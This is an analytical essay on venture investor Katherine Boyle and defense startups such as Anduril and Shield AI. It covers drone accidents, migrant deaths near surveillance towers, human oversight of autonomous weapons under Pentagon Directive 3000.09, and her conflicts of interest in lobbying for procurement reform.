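Shield AI's best-documented failures involve the V-BAT's propeller. In April 2024, it partially amputated three fingers of a US Navy sailor who was helping the aircraft land. According to DroneXL's *Shield AI V-BAT severs Romanian officer's fingers* (2026), Shield AI added new landing gear and warning stickers, and modified the drone so that nobody had to help it launch or land. Co-founder Ryan Tseng then called the V-BAT "tip to tail, just a radically better airplane". Jeans's *Drone crashes and severed fingers* reports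 that remark alongside a second accident. On May 12, 2026, during an exercise off Texas, a V-BAT propeller severed two fingers of a Romanian Navy official and fractured a third.

Hoodline's *Texas drone drill turns bloody for Romanian Navy officer* (2026) reports that Shield AI blamed the second accident on a breach of safety procedures, not a defect. That may be true, but tired crews on a moving deck will sometimes break procedures, and a good design allows for that. The injuries are almost no evidence of how well Hivemind works, since it could fly the aircraft perfectly and the propeller could still injure someone's hand. Fortune (2025) reported that the first accident hurt Shield AI's 2024 revenue.

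### Deaths near the border towers

Anduril's border towers have been in service longer than most of its weapons, and journalists have examined their record more closely. *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026), an MIT Technology Review investigation, begins with José Morales Bernal, who crossed into New Mexico on April 8, 2024, within range of three towers. All three were Anduril's, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026). Landfill workers noticed him before the Border Patrol did, and he died of exposure 360 feet from the nearest tower.

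The journalists compared nearly 4,000 places where people had found human remains with the positions of nearly 600 towers. Between 2015 and early 2026, more than 1,050 people died within the advertised range of a tower made by Elbit Systems, General Dynamics or Anduril. More than 110 of these deaths, or about a tenth, have occurred within range of Anduril's towers since 2021.

Neither number is a failure rate, because the government puts towers where people cross, and some deaths would occur near them even if the equipment worked well. Nobody has published how many people the towers helped agents rescue. A small share for Anduril also isn't evidence that its towers are better than the others, since Anduril's were in place for only part of the period.

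A person within a tower's range may still be hidden from its camera. Graciela Gómez Hernández died near San Diego in September 2025, a mile from a General Dynamics tower and 1.4 miles from an Anduril tower on the other side of a hill. Reporters counted at least 138 sets of remains within range of towers in the area over four years, and a terrain analysis suggested that a camera would have had a clear view of more than half of the sites where they were found, according to Newsroom America's *Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Occurred Within Range of Border Surveillance Towers* (2026). Hills therefore explain some of the deaths, but probably not most of them.

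Current and former agents gave other explanations, saying that software had mistaken groups of people for cattle, towers had missed crossings, and agents were stretched too thin to answer alerts. The first complaint is awkward for Anduril, which first promoted Lattice as able to tell a person from a cow. However, General Dynamics also sells towers with AI, so the mistake may not have been Lattice's. Anduril replied that CBP operates the towers after delivery and that a nearby incident doesn't mean a tower missed anything. That is correct, and if a tower raised an alert that nobody answered, the failure was CBP's.

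CBP could settle much of this by checking, for each death, whether a tower recorded a track and whether an agent opened the alert. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) reports that sources told the journalists CBP has never done such an audit, although it has had the means since at least 2015. CBP plans to have about 2,300 towers by 2034, up from 803 in June 2026.

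Better detection might not reduce deaths at the border, and could increase them even if Anduril's towers work as intended. *A $10 Million Scarecrow* (2021) reports that people who have studied border surveillance believe it has helped drive deaths to record highs. The usual explanation is that people take longer and more dangerous routes to avoid it.

### Boyle's answer on ethics

On the October 2024 panel, a questioner asked about the ethics of investing in and building such products. Mathews reported that Boyle said the products let the US military operate more precisely and do less harm to civilians. She also said that any war should end "as quickly as possible".

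Boyle's answer addressed the weapons' effects, not who controls them. She has said little in public about whether a person must approve each attack or what limits autonomy should have. Anduril's Palmer Luckey has gone further, arguing that there is nothing moral about a land mine that can't tell a school bus from a Russian tank, and that smarter weapons are an improvement. Boyle may or may not share this view.

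Precise aim also doesn't ensure the right target. In August 2021 an American drone crew followed a white car around Kabul for about eight hours and then hit it accurately with a missile. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, including seven children.

Boyle could reply that better sensors and software reduce mistakes in identifying targets as well as in aiming. An uncrewed aircraft can also wait and look again, because holding fire doesn't put a pilot at risk. I see no reason in principle why this couldn't work.

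But the evidence would have to come from tests of identification, such as how often the software labels a civilian truck as military. Accurate aim doesn't show that the software has identified the target correctly.

### One operator and thirty drones

If one person supervises 30 armed drones and each drone proposes a target every five minutes, that person has to review 360 proposals an hour, or one every ten seconds without a break. If one proposal in ten is wrong, the operator would see 36 wrong targets an hour and, even after catching half of them, would approve 18.

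If a proper check takes a minute, the operator can check only 60 proposals an hour. If the rules require a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, so the drones hold fire on the other 300 and lose some real targets. Under rules that require only a human on the loop, a person supervises and can stop an attack, so the 300 go ahead unless the operator intervenes, including about 30 wrong ones. The military could instead give each operator five drones, which would produce 60 proposals an hour, but it would then need six operators for 30 drones. Much of the saving that makes large drone fleets attractive comes from employing fewer operators.

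Real operators may do worse than this, because people tend to stop checking a machine that has often been right. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries, whose crews had seconds to judge the system's output, shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. But people also make fatal mistakes when the machine is right. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard, although the ship's system showed it climbing, not diving to attack. Adding a person therefore helps only if that person has enough time and information to question the machine's output.

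### The Pentagon's rule

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human in the loop. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, including those that an operator supervises. Senior officials must normally review such a weapon before development and again before the military fields it, with exceptions for some defensive systems.

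"Appropriate" can be interpreted broadly. A commander who chooses an area, a time limit and a type of target before launch may satisfy the rule without seeing any individual target. In the example above, the directive doesn't set a minimum time per decision or a maximum number of drones per operator.

Outsiders also can't check how the Pentagon applies it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, so the public can't tell which of Anduril's weapons, if any, have gone through a review.

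On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, concerned that a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit human judgment. The deadline passed on September 3, and no replacement appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest known text.

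CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the whole chain from sensor to strike. This would matter for Lattice. A missile that flies to coordinates a person has approved doesn't look autonomous, but if software found the target, labeled it and recommended the missile, most of the judgment happened before the person saw anything. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the existing definitions instead, because people already use several competing terms interchangeably.

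### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly because it considered current models too unreliable to select targets alone.

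The Pentagon has a fair argument that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how to fight, and that a commander can't depend on software that a company might switch off during a war. Anthropic's defenders can answer that a company is free to decline a sale, and that its engineers may know better than the buyer where the product fails. NSPM-11 largely favors the government's position by limiting vendors' ability to disable, degrade or materially modify AI systems, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* explains.

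Boyle doesn't appear to have taken a public position on the dispute. Her definition of American Dynamism doesn't settle it, because both sides could say they were supporting the national interest.

### Does autonomy deter war?

Autonomous systems could also start or widen a fight. If each side's drones treat the other's sudden movements as an attack, they could exchange fire before anyone understood what had happened. But losing a machine rather than a person can give leaders a reason to hold back. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He had hours to consider the decision, though, and a clash between drone swarms might not allow that much time.

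Even if Boyle's claim about precision is true of each strike, cheap weapons could increase total civilian harm by making strikes more frequent. If new drones halve the civilian harm from each strike, but leaders order three times as many strikes because no pilots are at risk, total harm rises by half.

Her best reply is deterrence, since a country that can afford thousands of drones can make an invasion very expensive. The Pentagon is planning on that scale. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced the command in September 2026 and that it should reach initial capability by October 1, 2027. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", or making the enemy spend more than the United States does.

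But low cost helps an attacker too, and China can build cheap drones in very large numbers. Deterrence also depends on what an opponent believes about the weapons. Chinese planners can read about the idled boats and the Altius crashes, and a drone's success in Ukraine would give them more reason to worry than its maker's fundraising would.

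## Conflicts of interest between investor and advocate

Boyle's fourth premise is that what makes money for investors also serves the country. She has a conflict of interest if money could sway her advice about what the country should buy, whether or not it does. Disclosing a financial stake helps listeners allow for it but doesn't remove the conflict. An adviser with a stake can still be right, or be wrong for some other reason.

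Boyle's two-year warning of December 2021, which proved wrong, is a good example of this conflict, since the production contracts she asked for would have helped companies she had backed. But General C.Q. Brown, then the Air Force chief of staff, made much the same prediction at that weekend's defense conference, saying that without such contracts "all that venture capital is just gonna walk" (quoted in Acquisition Talk). Brown had no venture fund to promote, so people could evidently make this mistake without a financial motive.

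### What Boyle stands to gain

a16z bought its first Anduril shares in 2019, in a round that valued the company at more than $1 billion, according to Marinova (2019), in *Secretive Defense Tech Startup Anduril Reaches Unicorn Status*. A venture firm mostly invests other people's money, from pension funds, universities and wealthy families. It typically charges them about 2% a year and keeps about 20% of any profit. The partners divide most of that profit share, known as carried interest.

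Suppose a fund paid $20 million for 2% of a company worth $1 billion, and later share issues cut its stake to 1%. If the company reached Anduril's current valuation of $90 billion, the stake would be worth $900 million. The firm would receive 20% of the $880 million profit, or $176 million. These figures are an illustration, since neither a16z nor General Catalyst publishes the size of Boyle's share.

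Boyle may have no claim on the profit from a16z's 2019 investment, because the firm hired her two years later (Ulevitch, 2021) and partners don't usually share in deals made before they arrive. But a16z has since bought more Anduril shares. General Catalyst, her former firm, may also owe her part of its profit, as partners who leave often keep what they have already earned. And if Anduril does well, a16z will find it easier to raise its next defense fund.

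Sources disagree about whether Boyle has been a director of Anduril or only an observer. A director votes and has a legal duty to the company and its shareholders, while an observer attends board meetings without a vote. The Org, a directory of company staff, has one profile that lists her as an observer and another that puts her on the board from March 2019. Her a16z biography lists no role at Anduril, though it lists observer seats at Saronic and the missile maker Castelion, so she is probably not an Anduril director now. She may have been an observer while at General Catalyst, but the profiles are too unreliable to rule out a full seat.

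Her current directorships include Apex Space, which builds satellites; Northwood Space, which builds ground stations for them; and Hadrian, which makes aerospace and defense parts in automated factories. These companies could all gain if the Pentagon bought more from new suppliers, even if Anduril won none of the orders.

### What she has disclosed

Boyle is open about investing in defense. Her biography highlights her early investment in Anduril, and in her Noahpinion interview she identified Flock Safety, a public-safety company, as an a16z portfolio company.

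She disclosed less in a Fox News op-ed she wrote with Tim Sheehy, a Republican senator from Montana. *US could lose next major war due to Pentagon's 'broken' acquisition system* (Sheehy and Boyle, 2025) argues for rules that would help newer defense companies, but its text doesn't mention that a16z owns shares in several of them. Sheehy's office gave her a16z title when it republished the piece. Readers who knew the firm could guess that it had invested in such companies, but many Fox News readers probably didn't know the firm.

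Boyle also sat on the board of The Free Press, which published her 2023 speech, until its sale to Paramount Skydance in 2025. Neither her a16z biography nor the one in Shawn Ryan Show's *SRS #216 Katherine Boyle* gives the date she joined, so she may have joined after the speech. If she was already a director, The Free Press should have told its readers that and disclosed her investments in weapons makers. Her original audience, at a defense investment summit, had little need to be told about the investments.

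### From changing the culture to changing the law

In her December 2021 thread, Boyle wrote that the Pentagon "doesn't need acquisition reform". When Noah Smith asked her in 2022 whether venture capitalists should lobby Congress to change procurement, she said lobbying meant pushing for a policy change and "We aren't doing that". She pointed out that the law already required the Pentagon to prefer commercial technology. She argued that the underlying problem was culture, which another law wouldn't fix.

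In September 2025 Boyle and two colleagues launched a campaign to put five changes into the annual defense bill, which was lobbying by the definition she gave in 2022. *Why America Needs Dynamic Defense Reform* (Ulevitch, Boyle and Cronin, 2025), the post that launched the campaign, approvingly quotes a congressman who wanted to blow up the system rather than tweak it.

a16z's *Dynamic Tech Defense Reform* lists what the campaign wanted, and a16z's *Defense Acquisition Reform* gives the firm's account of what it got. The bill passed the House by 312 votes to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, and the president signed it on December 18, 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *Defense Funding and Policies Set for Next Year* (2025).

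| Proposed change | Benefit to a startup | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Buy commercial products by default | It could sell a finished product without waiting for a custom program | Partly passed: easier commercial buying, but not the full mandate |
| Put related programs under one executive | The executive could switch to its product if another failed | Passed |
| Count only bad past performance | It would lose nothing by having no record | Partly passed: commercial work can now count, but so can a good government record |
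| Widen the "nontraditional" category of contractor | More companies could avoid costly accounting rules | Failed, but companies already in the category won new exemptions |
| Judge procurement officers on speed and new approaches | An officer would risk less by choosing it | Passed |

Congress may have come closer to the commercial mandate than a16z's account suggests. Officials must now give a written, senior-level justification when they bypass a commercial product, according to the National Law Review. The law firm PilieroMazza says the defense secretary must also explain how officials can use demonstrations and tests instead of a company's past performance. This would help a startup that has a working drone but no previous contract.

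The fourth proposal matters most for Anduril. A company can lose its nontraditional status by performing a single contract under the full federal cost-accounting standards, which are rules for recording costs so that the government can check them. a16z wanted the status to depend instead on whether the government reimburses much of the company's spending on research and bids. A company of any size that paid for its own research could then win billions of dollars in contracts and still count as nontraditional.

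*How Billion-Dollar Companies May Benefit From One Defense Bill Provision* (2026), a Military.com article, reported that Congress had passed such a rule as section 821. a16z says Congress did not expand the definition enough, and its account is more believable because the firm would have gained from announcing a victory. The proposal was also section 821 in the Senate's version, so the article may have described that earlier text.

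Even so, growing startups gained a lot. Congress raised the minimum contract value for the accounting standards from $2.5 million to $35 million, according to Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026). The $20 million production contracts that Boyle proposed in 2022 would now fall below that minimum. Congress also exempted nontraditional contractors altogether, as Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* explains. Small businesses were already exempt, so the main beneficiaries are companies that have outgrown that status.

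These exemptions are a good test of premise 4. Suppose a drone costs $100,000 to build and sells for $300,000. Some of the difference may fairly repay the company's research. If the Pentagon can see the costs, it can bargain over the rest, but otherwise it needs a competitor to offer a lower price. The exemption therefore serves investors with or without real competition, but serves taxpayers mainly when there is some. This fits awkwardly with Boyle's advice to choose a few winners.

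### Why did she change her mind?

Sheehy and Boyle write that the Pentagon takes almost 12 years to deliver the first version of a new weapon. They add that a war with China could use up America's long-range anti-ship missiles in a week. The launch post blames "Soviet-style central planning". These are reasons to want reform, but they don't explain why Boyle changed her mind. Procurement was already slow in 2021, and the mergers she complains about began in the 1990s.

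TBPN Digest's summary of a September 2025 interview suggests a practical reason, which is that she saw real agreement among Congress, the Pentagon and both parties for the first time. It makes sense to take up a cause once it can succeed, but in 2022 she had objected that a new law wouldn't solve the problem, not that it couldn't pass. The proposal on procurement officers fits her earlier view best, since it uses the law to change the incentives behind the culture.

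A less flattering explanation is that a16z's companies had grown. In 2021 they mostly needed a first large order, but by 2025 some were running into rules written for big contractors. In the same summary, Boyle complained that the Pentagon still treated Anduril, with its thousands of employees, as a newcomer. Both explanations could be true, and her public statements don't show which mattered more.

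### a16z and the Pentagon's advisers

a16z also spends heavily on politics. It was one of the main funders of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group, in the 2024 elections, and in 2025 it helped launch Leading the Future, an AI group with more than $100 million in commitments. Neither group is about weapons, but large donors tend to get a hearing on other subjects too.

People also move between investment firms and government. Scott Kupor, a longtime a16z managing partner, became head of the federal personnel office in 2025. In the other direction, The New York Times counted at least 50 former Pentagon and national-security officials working in defense-related venture capital or private equity at the end of 2023. They bring useful knowledge of what the military needs, but current officials who hope for such a job may be reluctant to upset a potential employer.

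In June 2026 Hegseth appointed Marc Andreessen to the Defense Policy Board, whose 15 members advise the Pentagon's leaders on strategy and the makeup of US forces. The board doesn't award contracts. Boyle is not a member, according to the Department of War's list.

*Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon's board, and the old line blurs* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Andreessen's financial disclosure is confidential. The government's description of the form, *Confidential Financial Disclosure*, says filers don't have to give the value of their assets. Ethics officials use the form to decide when an adviser must stay out of a matter or can have a waiver, according to the Department of the Interior's *SGEs and Financial Disclosure Reporting*. The public knows that a16z owns Anduril shares but can't see what Andreessen reported.

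The conflict-of-interest law covers particular matters, such as a contract, but generally not broad strategy. Andreessen would normally have to stay out of a decision on an Anduril contract, but he could probably advise the Pentagon to rely more on autonomous drones, advice that could be worth more to a16z than any one contract.

Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, worried that some members were there "to raid the cupboards" for information that would help their employers, according to Raw Story's *'Here to raid the cupboards?'* (2026), which relays reporting from The Guardian. The article also reports that Anduril's federal funding rose from about $760 million to $1.25 billion between comparable periods before and after the 2025 change of administration. That increase came before Andreessen's appointment, so his seat can't explain it.

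The board also had conflicts of interest before Silicon Valley became interested in it. In 2003, nine of its 30 members had ties to defense contractors, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Half of new Pentagon advisory board works for military industry*. On the new board, at least eight of 15 have close ties to the defense industry or foreign governments. The two counts use different definitions, so they don't show exactly how much worse the problem has become.

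Anduril's Palmer Luckey has a more direct conflict. *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (McQue and Bowman, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Luckey and Musk took roles in a Pentagon autonomous-weapons study whose recommendations could benefit their companies.

### Which threats and which weapons?

Some critics object more to how venture capital makes money than to particular appointments. They include Elke Schwarz, who has written about venture capital's demand for fast growth, and Michael Brenes and William Hartung, who wrote the Quincy Institute's paper on private finance and war. Amey and Responsible Statecraft focus on the board's members, including Andreessen. The evidence about Boyle herself is narrower and consists mainly of her investments, her reversal on procurement law and the missing disclosure in the op-ed.

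A $1 billion fund that wants to triple its money has to return $3 billion. If half of that comes from one company in which the fund owns 10%, the company must be worth $15 billion. At Lockheed's ratio of value to sales, it would need to sell about $8 billion of equipment a year, more than three times Anduril's 2025 revenue. The fund therefore needs the Pentagon to start buying something new on a very large scale, preferably within about ten years, the usual life of a fund.

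A large and imminent threat makes that more likely. The launch post says China "is preparing to invade Taiwan as early as 2027". In 2023 William Burns, then the CIA director, said that Xi Jinping had told his forces to be ready by 2027, but that this didn't mean he had decided to invade. The post leaves out that distinction. However, many politicians and military officers who aren't raising funds have also treated 2027 as a likely date for war, so money may not be the reason for the omission.

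The missile shortage is a better example of how a stake could affect the choice of weapons. Lockheed makes the long-range anti-ship missile that runs out first in the war games. The most direct response would be to order more from Lockheed and pay for a bigger production line. Sheehy and Boyle instead use the shortage to argue for opening the market to new companies. They may be right over ten years, since a second supplier would make the country less dependent on one factory, but a new missile maker would do little to help in a war in 2027.

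Even if every profitable investment served the country, venture capitalists would still neglect much useful work because its market is too small. A company that makes better spare parts for old trucks might save the Army a lot of money and never be worth $15 billion. Boyle accepts this limit when she insists that American Dynamism companies earn ordinary venture returns.

### Boyle's possible defenses

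In the Noahpinion interview, Boyle answered suspicions of self-interest by saying that America's ironic culture treats anyone who tries to build something noble as naive or "worse, self-interested". She wants people to admire builders rather than cynics. Her complaint is fair as a response to lazy criticism, but a sincere patriot can still overestimate a company she has spent years helping.

Venture capitalists risk some of their own money, as her supporters could add, but most of the money belongs to the fund's outside investors, and the partners often contribute just a few percent. In the earlier example, the partners would receive 20% of the profit on a success, but if they had put up 2% of the fund, they would bear only $400,000 of a $20 million loss. They would still lose time and reputation, and a partner who keeps failing will struggle to raise another fund.

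The prime contractors also lobby, and Lockheed alone spends more than $10 million a year on it. If startups stayed silent, Congress would hear mainly from companies that benefit from the old rules. This is a strong reason to let investors argue for reform, but it doesn't make their arguments more credible.

The best defense is that expertise comes from involvement. Boyle has spent years with founders and procurement officers, and someone outside the industry would probably know much less about why startups fail to win orders. The Pentagon can use that knowledge without relying on her judgment of particular products. For example, she could explain how a rule blocks new companies, while testers with no shares in any of them decide whose drone works.
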